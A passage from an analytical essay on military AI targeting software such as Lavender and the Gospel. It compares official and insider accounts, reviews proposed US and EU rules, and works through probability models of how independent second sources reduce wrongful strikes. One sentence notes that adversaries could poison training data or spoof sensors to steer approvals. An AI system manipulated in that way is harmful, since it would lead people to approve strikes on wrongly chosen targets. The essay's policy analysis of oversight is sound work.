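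A voice on the phone is also a poor second source. It comes from the same device that may have led the software to the wrong person, and the officer reportedly listened only for the speaker's sex. Listening for longer might have helped, for example if relatives addressed the cousin by his own name, but hearing enough calls and comparing them with what the military knew about Karel would take more than 20 seconds.

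### The Israeli military's account

In its April 2024 reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied using any AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. This denial is hard to reconcile with Unit 8200's own presentation, if Human Rights Watch is right to connect the tool in the presentation with Lavender. In its longer statement, as updated in October 2026, the IDF still calls Lavender a database but makes the narrower claim that the tools do not select targets autonomously.

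| Point | Insiders' account | IDF's account | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Lavender does | Rates how likely each person is to be a militant | Organizes and cross-references existing intelligence | Yes, given the denial in April 2024 |
| Weight of its output | For a time, officers had to treat it essentially as an order | A person's inclusion in the database cannot be the sole basis for identifying a target | Yes |
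| Number of sources | Two pieces, then one, and sometimes none | No number | Only over "none" |
| Human check | Sometimes only whether the target was male | An analyst's independent examination of whether the target meets the legal definition | Yes |
| Approval | An officer signs off | An intelligence officer approves the target and a commander decides on the strike | No |

The cut from two pieces of intelligence to one is consistent with the IDF's statement, because a military that requires one additional piece is not relying solely on Lavender. The phrase "sole basis" therefore sets a very low minimum. Read literally, it might even allow a strike based on Lavender and a male voice. The requirement for an independent examination rules that out, because being male does not make someone a member of an armed group.

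This requirement leaves a gap because the IDF requires the analyst's examination to be independent, while the target-bank rule required independent sources. An analyst who distrusts the software but rereads the same file could reach a judgment independent of the software's while still relying on the same data.

The IDF comes closest to requiring more data in its account of the Gospel, where analysts examine the sources behind a suggestion and add others only "to the extent additional sources are relevant". The wording does not specify who decides what is relevant. The IDF describes no equivalent step for Lavender. It says Lavender complements existing processes for identifying operatives but does not explain what those processes require.

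In November 2023, the IDF wrote on its website that the Gospel's goal was "a complete match" between its recommendation and the identification made by a person, according to a translation in The Washington Times. Such a match is a reasonable test of whether software can imitate an analyst, but it does not corroborate the target if both used the same data, because both could be wrong.

Elliott, in *Expedient or Reckless?*, argued in April 2024 that the military's and the officers' accounts could be partly reconciled. He suggested that the military was describing the purpose of its tools and the intended process, while the officers were describing what happened under pressure. He noted that the military had not explicitly denied the 20-second reviews. He also cited two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who wrote that the software's recommendations go to a "target room" where lawyers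 and more senior intelligence officers examine them. Mimran said that those reviewers sometimes reject targets.

Cox, a former military lawyer, commented below Elliott's article that scholars should treat reports from unnamed sources with extreme caution. The objection is fair, and it applies equally to the claims that a two-piece rule existed and that soldiers ignored it. But the Post reported that Israel makes it a crime to describe military technology without government approval, so insiders would have had trouble speaking openly even if their accounts were true.

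Elliott's explanation works if a soldier skipped a step, since a written procedure can exist even when someone breaks it. It works less well for Abraham's central claim, that the military itself authorized officers to act on Lavender's output without checking the underlying intelligence. The military says its directives always require an examination. Unless a separate order suspended that requirement, one of the two accounts is wrong.

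### The unpublished procedure

The Intelligence Directorate's standard operating procedure is the document most likely to settle the dispute. The IDF says that the procedure binds all intelligence officers and, together with related instructions, sets clear requirements for when and how to designate a target. The military did not publish the text with this description, so it is unclear whether the procedure sets a minimum number of sources, defines independence or treats junior and senior militants differently. The two-piece rule could have been part of the procedure, or a local instruction that a less senior officer could change.

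The October 2026 description may not match the version of the procedure that applied in October 2023, because the IDF refers to the regulations "in force" and says that it updates the procedure as needed. The IDF told the Guardian that its legal practice and policy had not changed during the war, but that sentence was about who counts as a lawful target. A military can keep the same definition of a militant while accepting weaker evidence that someone meets it.

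The text of the rule would not settle everything. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims unless the military gives full access to its systems. Records of individual nominations would be especially useful, because they could show which pieces of intelligence the analysts counted as corroboration and whether Lavender had already used them.

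They could also show how many nominations failed the two-piece test before the military relaxed it, a number that neither investigation reports. If hardly any failed, dropping the second piece barely reduced accuracy, but if many did, the military gave up a check that it knew was catching mistakes.

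## What a corroboration rule for machine nominations would have to say

Israel's procedure is secret, so a military that wanted to require corroboration of software nominations would have no public text to copy. Legislators, officers and researchers have proposed other controls on this kind of software, mostly in 2026. The requirements discussed below mainly cover testing, human responsibility and record-keeping, and none sets a minimum number of sources for a nomination.

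### From "not the sole basis" to a fixed number

Safeguards that sound alike can require very different amounts of work. The table lists five, roughly from weakest to strongest. The last column gives the least an analyst could do to satisfy each one in the case of Karel, whose cousin now carries the phone registered in Karel's name.

| Demand | Closest example | Least an analyst could do |
|---|---|---|
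| Software output is not the sole basis for a strike | The Israeli military's statement about Lavender | Add one weak fact, such as that the phone's user is a man |
| An analyst cross-checks the output | The Israeli military's account of the Gospel | Reread the phone records that the software used |
| Verification exists independently of the software | A draft script for Australian legal officers | Find the same phone records in another database |
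| A particular discipline agrees | The 2009 US standard for the Afghan target list, which required two human sources | Ask two informants whether Karel is a member |
| A fixed number of independent sources agree | Unit 8200's reported two-source rule for its target bank | Find two unconnected sources who confirm that Karel is a member |

Even the last requirement would miss the mistake, because it does not specify which fact the sources must support. The two-source minimum comes from older military rules and does little good without further conditions.

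In 2026 The Cove, a professional forum for the Australian Army, published an article with five draft procedures for commanders who receive recommendations from software. In its scenario, a commander has 90 seconds to decide on a target recommended by an ally's software, and a legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The legal officer first asks whether the target is lawful "on the verification we hold, independent of the AI".

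This question is useful because it directs the officer to evidence instead of another opinion. But like the examination that the Israeli military requires, it doesn't specify whether the evidence must come from outside the software's data. Thirty seconds is also only long enough to find out what verification the staff already have. Another draft, the "second pair of eyes" rule, requires a second authority for riskier strikes but doesn't require that person to have any new information.

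Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, propose an EU regulation that would set a minimum review time before anyone can act on a recommendation and require software to show its reasoning and a confidence score. They argue that the errors in Gaza and Iran happened because the militaries had not built proper review into the process, not because urgency made review impossible. A minimum review time would make it easier to consult a second source, but an analyst could spend that time rereading the file. A confidence score would not help much with Karel, since the software could give him a high score precisely because his cousin's calls were in his file.

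The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, a bill Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in the U.S. Senate in June, focuses on approving the software. It treats AI used for intelligence fusion or target recommendation in lethal operations as high-consequence. Before the military deploys such a system, an official at least as senior as an under secretary of defense or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to determine in writing that it has met requirements for testing, legal review, logging and training. Like the accuracy sample for Lavender, this approval cannot replace a check on each nomination.

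### The US defense bill for fiscal 2027

The House version of the annual US defense bill covers target development directly. Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would give the Pentagon one year after enactment to update its policies on autonomous weapons and on AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions about using force. The update would include Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomy in weapons. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called the extension to planning and target selection a "big change."

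The new policies would have to include requirements for approval, validation, oversight, operator override, auditability, testing, training and periodic review. Section 1513 does not mention independent verification or a second source. Its validation requirement applies to categories of systems, but is easy to misread because US targeting staff also use "validation" for a check on an individual target.

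The Pentagon could still add a corroboration rule, because the section mostly lists topics and leaves their content to the secretary of defense. But the section also calls for requirements that are "operationally responsive" and "combat-effective", which would give officials grounds to reject a rule that slowed strikes. Existing operations could continue while the Pentagon wrote the new policies.

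The House passed the bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July 2026. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reported that most Democrats opposed it because of the war in Iran, and that Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version a week earlier for the same reason. The contents were still in dispute on 12 November, when Ioanes (2026), in *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*, described an effort to remove provisions on developing weapons technology with Israel. The text of section 1513 described here came from a subcommittee in May, and Congress could amend or drop it.

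A Senate panel has also approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the defense bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. Human authority is worth protecting, but it does not improve the evidence for a strike. Colonel Klein had full authority over the strike at Kunduz and still relied on one informant for the claim that no civilians were present. In July, Wilbanks and Chappell wrote in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) that important gaps in protecting civilians remained.

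A written rule may also matter more as software takes over planning because, as Bryan Clark pointed out, conventional planning involves many people with different expertise who check one another's work. An imagery specialist and an informant's handler might notice a contradiction even if no rule required them to compare their information. If software combines that information, a rule has to require someone to make the comparison.

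### New features and new sources

According to Wolf, an operator can catch a mistaken nomination either by reassessing data the software has already used or by considering another characteristic of the person or object that the software has not used.

A new feature can be very informative. In one of Wolf's hypothetical examples, a person with nine suspicious characteristics has a 90 percent chance of belonging to an armed group, but the chance falls to 0.1 percent if that person is a woman. As with Lavender, though, checking the person's sex would not protect wrongly nominated men.

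Wolf also notes that operators may apply the feature badly because they are tired or inexperienced, or because the feature is hard to observe. The benefit depends on how many mistakes remain after the existing checks, which is one reason Wolf wants militaries to measure the software's error rate first.

The distinction is a useful start for a corroboration rule, but the rule should require both a new source and new information. Listening for a male voice on Karel's phone adds a feature but no new source. Suppose instead that the software nominates a building because satellite images show vans arriving at night. A drone that films the same vans is a new source, but it only confirms that the vans exist without showing what they carry. Someone who has been inside the building and seen weapons would meet both requirements.

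### What the rule covers and counts

An analyst could escape a corroboration rule by copying a name from the software's list into a new file and presenting it as a human nomination. The rule therefore needs to define machine nominations broadly. The House bill's phrase "support, recommend, or materially influence" would work well, because the software influenced the analyst's choice even if the analyst typed the name.

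The rule must specify whether it counts sources or intelligence disciplines. It makes more sense to count independent sources and prefer that they come from different disciplines, as missile warning does with satellites and radars. A rule that counted sources without requiring independence would accept two brothers who had heard the same rumor. Counting only disciplines would exclude two strangers who separately recognized the same man, yet allow the combination of a detainee and phone monitoring that failed in Takhar.

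The rule would also have to state which fact each source must support. Wolf points out that US and NATO targeting procedures do not separate class from identity, probably because soldiers who encounter a target in person usually need to establish only one. If a military just added "two sources" to its current procedure, its staff could use both sources to confirm class and never check identity.

A strict rule would require two sources each for the target's class, identity and location, but one source could count toward more than one of these facts. Two neighbors who know Karel, know that he is a fighter and have just seen him enter the house would be enough. A more lenient rule might accept one outside source per fact. This would take less work, but one neighbor who confused the cousins could then cause a wrong identification to pass the check.

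The rule also needs to define "support", or analysts could count anything that fits the nomination, including more proxy features. If Karel is a target because he carries ammunition for an armed group, a witness who saw him carrying it supports the nomination directly, while a witness who says he often changes phones only adds another proxy. At least one source for class should have observed the fact that makes the target lawful. Otherwise an analyst could collect many accurate reports of suspicious habits about a man who has done nothing to make himself a target.

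### Keeping the sources outside the software

The rule would have to say that live inputs, meaning the data the software searched to make this nomination, don't count as independent sources. Otherwise, an analyst could take a call from Karel's file and present it as a second source.

The clause should also cover changes in the score after nomination. If a new informant accuses Karel and staff add the report to the database, his score may rise. An analyst could then cite the informant and the higher score as two sources, although the informant's report caused the increase. The rule should fix the score at nomination and exclude later increases as corroboration.

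A rule that excluded only sources of live inputs would still accept someone who had supplied the software's training examples. The Lavender case showed how an informant's old accusations could affect a new score. The strictest rule would exclude everyone who had ever contributed to the training data, but this might disqualify most of a military's experienced informants. A workable compromise would exclude a source who had labeled the nominated person or building, or any person or building closely connected to it. Some overlap between the source and the software would remain, because training examples can influence nominations of people with no obvious connection to those examples.

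Two sources can also make the same mistake without sharing any data. Wolf gives the example of software trained on a conflict in which most targets belong to one ethnic group. If the military uses it somewhere that civilians also belong to that group, it may nominate too many of them. An informant from a rival group might accuse the same people out of prejudice. Comparing databases would not reveal this shared bias, so whoever judges independence has to consider the sources' motives and assumptions as well as their records.

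Deception is another shared cause of error. Küsters and Conradie warn that an adversary could poison training data or feed false signals to sensors, so that a supervisor approves a target the adversary has effectively chosen. Keeping the second source outside the software makes such deception harder, though not impossible.

### Age and independence

A source can be accurate and independent but out of date. The rule should set different age limits for different facts, because a man's membership in a group may last for years while his location can change in minutes. A building stays where it is, but its use can change from one week to the next.

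The rule should measure the age of information from the date the source observed it. If the rule used the date of the report, an informant who last visited a building two years ago could describe it today and the information would count as new. If it used the date of the database entry, staff could make an old record look new by copying it into another file.

The analyst who prepared the nomination should not certify that its sources are independent. That analyst may be under pressure to produce targets. Intelligence agencies also usually conceal informants' identities, so the analyst may not know whether two reports under different code names came from the same person. The certifier needs access to the sources' identities and should not answer to the team that wants the strike approved. The US intelligence agencies that vet targets could do this, but vetting would have to become mandatory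 for machine nominations.

Sometimes the certifier will be unable to tell where a report came from. The Cove's draft procedures would flag a recommended target if the origin of the training data was unknown, but the flag would only change the paperwork and trigger a later review. A corroboration rule needs to be stricter and not count a source until someone has shown that it is independent. Otherwise, militaries with worse records would find the rule easier to satisfy.

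### Sources that disagree or report nothing

A rule that requires two sources to agree but ignores any that disagree rewards analysts for asking until they get two confirmations. Suppose a nomination is false and each source independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly confirming it. If an analyst chooses two sources in advance and requires both to confirm, the chance of a false approval is 1 percent. If the analyst can ask ten sources and keep any two confirmations, the chance rises to about 26 percent. The file would look the same in both cases, with two sources that agree.

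The analyst should therefore have to list every source consulted and every relevant report already on file. A credible contradiction should stop approval until someone explains the error or collects better evidence. Having more sources that agree should not be enough to override it, since the dissenting source may be the only one who knows that Karel gave away his phone. In a related provision, Gillibrand's Senate bill requires decision-makers to have procedures for referring uncertainty and anomalous outputs for further human review.

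A source's silence is evidence only if the source was well placed to notice something. The rule should require analysts to state in advance what each source would probably observe if the nomination were correct. Otherwise they could treat a lack of reported civilians as confirmation that none are present, even if nobody was in a position to see them.

### Waivers and records

Some targets, such as a missile launcher about to fire, leave no time for a second source. If the rule has no exception for them, commanders will probably ignore it when they feel they must, and may get used to doing so. If the exception is too broad, the rule stops applying as soon as a war becomes intense, as reportedly happened to much of the Lavender requirement.

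A waiver should apply to one target, expire quickly and come from a named officer senior to the person who would normally approve the strike. It should also identify the missing evidence, because "no second source for identity" gives the officer a much clearer decision than "urgent target". Local commanders should not be able to lower the required number of sources for a whole campaign.

Gillibrand's bill contains a possible model for urgent cases. It normally requires 15 days' notice to Congress before the first deployment of a category of high-consequence AI. In extraordinary circumstances, the secretary of defense may instead notify Congress within 48 hours afterward and explain what those circumstances were. A corroboration rule could let an officer waive the requirement orally during an attack, then require a written explanation within two days. The waiver would excuse the commander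 only from the military's own rule, and the strike would still have to be lawful.

The rule would have to require a record because nobody can enforce the other clauses without one. The Cove suggests recording the model, its confidence, the evidence used for verification and any warning about the training data. Küsters and Conradie suggest making tamper-proof targeting logs a minimum condition for lawful deployment. For a corroboration rule, the record should also show which fact each source supports, when the source observed it, why the certifier considered the source independent, and any contradictions or waivers. Staff should complete the record before the strike, except in urgent cases, so that they cannot search for a second source after something has gone wrong.

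The military should keep records of rejected nominations too. If it records only strikes, it cannot tell how many mistakes the rule has prevented or how many real targets the rule has kept it from striking. Section 1513 would require reports to Congress every six months through 2032 on which systems and uses the Pentagon had approved, restricted or suspended, but these reports might not show what happened to individual nominations.

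Records would also help with a reasonable objection to fixed rules. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general and the service's former chief information officer, supports legislative oversight but told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it would be hard to loosen restrictions promptly as AI improves. If capable second sources almost never contradicted a certain kind of nomination, a military would have evidence for relaxing the rule for that kind. Agreement from sources that merely repeat the software's data would not count as evidence, because such sources would almost never contradict it either.

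### A workshop on Canal Street

Suppose software nominates a two-story building on Canal Street as a workshop where an armed group assembles attack drones. It relied on satellite images of vans arriving on most nights, calls from a known drone engineer and a business register that lists an electronics firm at the address. The military's rule requires two independent sources for each fact, and any evidence about the building's current use must be less than 14 days old.

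The analyst offers six items as corroboration.

| Item | Certifier's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An informant, Ana, saw men fitting engines to drones six days ago and picked out the building in a photograph | Counts for class and identity | She saw the military use herself and has never contributed to the software's data |
| An allied agency reported a drone workshop in the building five days ago | Does not count | The ally's source is also Ana |
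| A captured delivery note lists 40 small engines for the address | Does not count | It is two months old, and the software had already used it |
| A drone filmed men unloading long crates there yesterday | Counts for location only | The video confirms the building's coordinates, but the crates could contain furniture |
| A ground survey, which the software did not use, gives the same coordinates | Counts for location | Surveyors measured the position separately |
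| The building's score rose this morning | Does not count | Staff had just added Ana's report to the database |

Under a rule that only counted items, there would be six in favor and none against. Under the full rule, location has two sources, but class and identity both depend on Ana. If she is lying or has picked out the wrong photograph, nothing else in the file would show it. The certifier refuses to approve the nomination and asks for another source who knows how the building is used.

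The staff find Marek, a delivery driver with no connection to Ana. He recognizes the building and says men were assembling drones there last week but moved all their equipment out three nights ago. Marek supports Ana on identity and on the building's past use, but contradicts the claim that it is still a workshop. Both could be telling the truth, because Ana visited six days ago, before the move. Her visit is still well within the age limit.

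Without a clause on disagreement, the analyst could quote only the first half of Marek's report and have two sources for everything. Under the rule, the analyst must include the whole report and try to resolve the conflict. A drone watches the building for two clear nights and records no vans. Since vans used to arrive on most nights, their absence is some evidence that the workshop has moved, although the group may only have paused its deliveries.

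The commander asks for a waiver, arguing that the group could use the drones against a nearby base within weeks. The senior officer refuses because there is still time to collect evidence and nobody has shown that the drones are in the building. The strike does not go ahead. If the workshop was there all along, the military has lost a chance to destroy it, and Marek's report and the missing vans will be on record as the reason.

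## How much error a second source removes

A corroboration rule takes time and causes a military to miss some real targets, so its value depends on how many mistakes it prevents. Public accounts of Lavender, the Gospel and Maven do not include the figures needed to calculate this. The following examples therefore use assumed rates to illustrate the arithmetic.

### Two kinds of error rate

A targeting system's "error rate" can mean the share of its nominations that are wrong or the share of civilians it wrongly nominates, and the two can be very different.

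In a district with 1,000 fighters and 100,000 civilians, software might nominate 900 of the fighters and 100 of the civilians. It would have wrongly nominated only 0.1 percent of the civilians, but one in ten of its 1,000 nominations would be a civilian. Lavender's reported accuracy of 90 percent was also the share of nominations that were correct.

In a district with 100,000 civilians and only 100 fighters, the same software will nominate 90 fighters and again 100 civilians. It still wrongly nominates 0.1 percent of civilians, but now 53 percent of its nominations are wrong because there are fewer fighters to find. A military therefore can't assume that the share of wrong nominations it measured in one place, or early in a war, will hold elsewhere or later.

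Human sources have the same problem. An informant might confirm 80 percent of the real fighters that officers ask him about and 10 percent of the civilians. If they ask about 900 fighters and 100 civilians, 99 percent of his confirmations will be right. If they ask about 100 fighters and 900 civilians, only 47 percent will be. The Admiralty scale grades a source on its history, so this informant could earn a high or a low grade depending on whom officers had asked him about.

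### Bayes' rule and the condition for multiplying

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, is simplest when written with odds. If 900 of 1,000 nominations are right, the odds that any one is right are 9 to 1.

The strength of a confirmation is its likelihood ratio. This is the probability that the source would confirm the nomination if it were right, divided by the probability that the source would confirm it if it were wrong. For the informant, the ratio is 80 percent divided by 10 percent, or 8. Bayes' rule is then:

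new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The informant's confirmation raises the odds that the nomination is right from 9:1 to 72:1. If the source were equally likely to confirm a right nomination and a wrong one, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the odds would not change. A ratio below 1 would lower the odds.

If a second source also has a ratio of 8, it is tempting to multiply again and get 576 to 1. That calculation is valid if the two sources are independent given whether the person is a target:

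P(both confirm | target) = P(first confirms | target) × P(second confirms | target)

The same equation must also hold for people who are not targets. Statisticians call this conditional independence.

Conditionally independent sources can still agree most of the time. *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) gives the example of flu, which causes both a sore throat and a fever. A sore throat makes a fever more likely because it suggests flu. But once a doctor knows that the patient has flu, the sore throat adds no information about the fever. Two good informants will likewise usually agree about Karel because both know the truth. The worry is that they might also agree when they are wrong.

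If the sources are not conditionally independent, the second ratio must account for the first source's confirmation. Multiplying the original ratios would count the shared information twice, a mistake that can also occur in systems that track one object with several sensors.

### A thousand nominations

In this example, software makes 1,000 nominations, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. Each source confirms 80 percent of the right ones. The table compares two cases. In the first, the sources are conditionally independent and each confirms 10 percent of the wrong nominations. In the second, 50 of the wrong nominations are shared errors that every source confirms, and each source confirms 10 percent of the other 50.

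| Sources required | Right nominations approved | Wrong nominations approved, no shared errors | Wrong nominations approved, 50 shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100 (10% of approvals) | 100 (10% of approvals) |
| One | 720 | 10 (1.4%) | 55 (7.1%) |
| Two | 576 | 1 (0.2%) | 50.5 on average (8.1%) |

Without shared errors, one source removes 90 of the 100 mistakes and a second removes nine of the remaining ten.

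The rule also rejects 324 of the 900 real targets, at least until the military finds better evidence. The first source fails to confirm 180 of them, and the second fails to confirm another 144. Requiring one source rejects two real targets for each mistake it prevents, while adding a second rejects 16 for each additional mistake it prevents. A commander might accept that ratio when planning to bomb homes but not when trying to stop rocket launchers from firing.

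### Why shared errors can make a second source counterproductive

With 50 shared errors, the second source raises the share of approvals that are wrong from 7.1 to 8.1 percent, because it rejects 20 percent of the remaining correct nominations but only about 8 percent of the remaining wrong ones. The first source has already caught most of the mistakes that the second could catch, and nearly all the rest are shared errors.

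Bayes' rule gives the same result. The second source confirms 80 percent of the right nominations that reach it and 92 percent of the wrong ones, so a confirmation has a likelihood ratio of 0.87 and is weak evidence that the nomination is wrong. An analyst would probably still find the file more convincing with two confirmations in it.

This result depends on the number of shared errors. If there were only ten, a second source would reduce the wrong share from 2.6 to 1.9 percent. With the other rates unchanged, the second source starts to do harm at 26 shared errors.

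The result also assumes that sources confirm shared errors more often than real targets. If they confirmed 80 percent of both, a second source would reduce the share of wrong targets from 5.9 to 5.3 percent. Either assumption could be realistic. A mistake can be easier to confirm than a real target, because a real fighter may work hard to leave few traces, while databases can copy a false phone registration perfectly.

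A military could easily miss shared errors if it only recorded how often its sources agree. The second source confirms 79 percent of the nominations that passed the first when there are no shared errors, and 81 percent when there are 50. But the proportion of wrong targets among those that pass both sources is more than 40 times higher in the second case. To detect the difference, the military would have to investigate whether approved targets were real.

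The *number* of wrong approvals still falls, from 55 to 50.5. If the list of nominations is fixed, the second source protects a few civilians, but the military loses 32 real targets for each mistake prevented. A military that wants a certain number of successful strikes may respond by generating more nominations. To approve 720 real targets under the two-source rule, it would need 1,250 nominations of the same quality, and about 63 wrong ones would pass, compared with 55 under the one-source rule.

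### One source for each fact

The example treats each nomination as right or wrong, but a strike depends on getting the target's class, identity and location right. Sources for the same fact combine very differently from sources for different facts.

Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* recounts an argument by the philosopher William Wimsatt that compares webs with chains. In a web, several independent lines of evidence support the same claim, and all of them would have to be misleading for the claim to be wrong. In a chain, every link has to hold, so the chain is no stronger than its weakest link.

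Karel's file would be a chain if it contained one source for each of the three facts. If each fact had a 95 percent chance of being right, and the errors were independent, all three would be right about 86 percent of the time, and about one strike in seven would be a mistake.

More sources for class would not help much. Even if they made it certain that Karel was a fighter, the chance that identity and location were both right would still be only about 90 percent. An analyst who already has good evidence for class should therefore look for a second source on identity or location, even if another informant on Karel's membership would be easier to find.

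### More analysts with the same evidence

A military could also try to reduce mistakes by having more analysts read the file. The mathematical case for this is the Condorcet jury theorem. If each member of a jury is more likely than not to be right, and their votes are independent given the truth, the probability that the majority is right approaches 100 percent as the jury grows. A jury of 101 people who are each right 60 percent of the time would reach the correct verdict about 98 percent of the time.

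Dietrich and List thought this result was too optimistic for real juries. In their example, the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene, and every juror finds the hair convincing. Adding a thousand jurors would not help, because they would all see the same hair.

In the classical theorem, the truth directly influences each juror's vote. In Dietrich and List's model, the truth influences the evidence, and the evidence influences the votes. The votes are independent given the evidence, but not given the truth. An observer who knows that a defendant is guilty and sees ten jurors vote to acquit can infer that the evidence is misleading and that the eleventh juror will probably vote to acquit too.

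The model also includes an ideal interpretation, the best conclusion anyone could draw from the evidence without knowing the truth. Each juror is more likely than not to reach it. Dietrich and List prove that as the jury grows, its majority becomes almost certain to match the ideal interpretation. The probability that the majority is right therefore approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

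Suppose the evidence in Karel's file points to the truth 90 percent of the time and each analyst interprets it correctly 80 percent of the time.

| Analysts voting | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 74% |
| 3 | 82% |
| 11 | 89% |
| Unlimited | 90% |

Additional analysts help at first, especially if the evidence is hard to interpret. Going from one analyst to 11 gains 15 percentage points, but adding any number beyond 11 can gain at most one more point.

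If Karel was equally likely to be a fighter or a civilian before anyone saw the file, even a unanimous vote by an enormous panel could not raise the probability that he is a fighter above 90 percent. A military that required 95 percent certainty would need new evidence. Dietrich and List make the same point about criminal trials, where evidence may be too weak to justify a conviction even if ten million jurors agree.

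The theorem assumes that analysts interpret the evidence independently and that each is more likely than not to interpret it correctly. Analysts who are exhausted or defer to a senior colleague may not meet these assumptions, so a real panel could perform worse than the table suggests. It could perform better only if its members knew something relevant that was not in the file, which would make them additional sources.

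### When the same source twice is better than two sources

Even if shared evidence limits accuracy, more varied evidence may not always be better. What philosophers call the variety-of-evidence thesis holds that, all else being equal, a more diverse set of evidence gives a hypothesis stronger support. Bovens and Hartmann's model in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* produces exceptions to this thesis.

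*The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau, 2013) presents a simplified version of the model, in which a source is either reliable and always right, or unreliable and random. In targeting, this version could describe a new informant who has a 20 percent chance of being reliable. If he is unreliable, he ignores the facts and accuses 20 percent of the people officers ask him about. Before he speaks, there is a 50 percent chance that Karel is a fighter.

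One accusation from this informant raises the probability to 69 percent. A second would raise it to 84 percent if it came from a separate informant of the same type, but to 88 percent if it came from the same informant. Someone who answered at random would accuse Karel twice only 4 percent of the time, so a repeated accusation is good evidence that the informant is reliable, and a reliable informant is always right.

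Claveau objects that unreliable sources rarely answer at random. A researcher who runs the same calculation twice on irrelevant data gets the same irrelevant answer both times. Claveau therefore replaces random answers with systematic bias. In this version, an informant with a grudge accuses Karel every time, so his second accusation leaves the probability at 69 percent. The separate informant still raises it to 84 percent, so varied sources give stronger evidence than a repeated one.

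Claveau's version better describes most of the errors that matter in targeting, such as a false phone registration, which stays false however often an analyst looks it up. Bovens and Hartmann's version is more relevant to random errors, such as sensor noise or a typist's slip. A second reading from the same sensor is a sensible way to catch those.

Even with systematic bias, the thesis does not always hold. When Claveau allowed sources to be partly independent, he found that slightly more independence could sometimes weaken the support for a hypothesis. This happened only when each source was at least 82 percent likely to be unreliable, so he suggested the thesis might still hold for reasonably trustworthy sources.

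Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, later found exceptions for trustworthy sources too. They considered sources that report signs of the truth, which may be absent even if the hypothesis is true. In one of their examples, a source is 75 percent likely to be reliable and reports a sign that occurs in 33 percent of true cases and 1 percent of false ones. The report raises the probability of the hypothesis from 50 to 79 percent. When the same source then reports a different, equally rare sign, the probability falls to 67 percent.

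An informant might report seeing Karel at a training camp, and then seeing him move weapons. If each sign is visible for only a third of real fighters, both would be visible for about a ninth of them. As the informant's accusations become more remarkable, it becomes more likely that he would accuse Karel whether or not they were true.

Another of Claveau and Grenier's examples uses two separate sources, each with a 50 percent chance of being reliable, and signs that occur in 25 percent of cases where the hypothesis is true and 1 percent of cases where it is false. The probability of the hypothesis rises to 85 percent if both sources report the same sign, but only to 79 percent if they report different signs. Here, two strangers who each saw Karel at the same training camp are better evidence than one who saw him at the camp and another who saw him moving weapons. This supports requiring sources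 to confirm the same specific fact, because with two vaguely incriminating reports, each claim may have only one source.

Claveau and Grenier conclude that the variety-of-evidence thesis is a rule of thumb. Even in the version with the most exceptions, more variety strengthened the support across about three-quarters of the range of possible values. They caution against reading such proportions as probabilities, since real cases may cluster anywhere in the range. A military could reasonably prefer varied sources by default, but it would still need to check whether a particular second source adds anything.

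### Ruling out an innocent explanation

Using sources from different disciplines is not a sufficient check. In *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, Stegenga and Menon distinguish probabilistic independence from ontic independence, which means that lines of evidence depend on different materials, assumptions or theories. They argue that ontic independence alone does not justify greater confidence in a hypothesis. In Karel's case, for example, the intercepted calls and the drone video both depended on one misattributed phone.

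Schupbach goes further and argues that probabilistic independence is the wrong way to understand much of the varied evidence that scientists value. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains from one plant species moving in water and thought the motion might be peculiar to that species. He tried pollen from other plants, which also moved. He then tried inorganic materials, including a fragment of the Sphinx. These moved too, which ruled out the theory that a vital force in living matter caused the motion. Physicists eventually concluded that movements within the liquid were pushing the particles.

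The experiments were far from independent. Most used similar equipment and the same liquid, so a fault in either could have affected all of them. Each new experiment was still valuable because it could rule out an explanation that the earlier ones had left open. In Schupbach's account, a new observation adds useful variety if the favored hypothesis strongly predicts it and a remaining rival strongly predicts its absence.

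For targeting, this suggests that a second source helps if it could rule out an innocent explanation that the first could not. An innocent explanation is any reason the first source might support the nomination even though the person or place is not a lawful target.

The first source against Karel was a series of calls between a phone registered in his name and a known commander. The calls have at least three possible innocent explanations.

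| Innocent explanation | A source that could rule it out | A source that could not |
|---|---|---|
| Karel gave the phone to his cousin | A camera that shows the caller's face | Another agency's copy of the phone register |
| Karel and the commander are relatives who discuss family matters | A witness who knows what Karel does for the group | Records of more calls between the two phones |
| The phone belongs to another man named Karel | A shopkeeper who sold him the phone and recognizes his photograph | A captured membership list that gives only the name |

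The sources in the last column fail the test because they would show the same thing if the innocent explanation were true, even though they may all be accurate and some come from a different discipline.

The test can also justify using similar sources. Two informants who live in the same village and hear the same gossip are not independent in most respects. But if the first knows Karel only by name and the second grew up with both cousins, the second could reveal that the wrong man has the phone. A strict ban on related sources would exclude the second informant.

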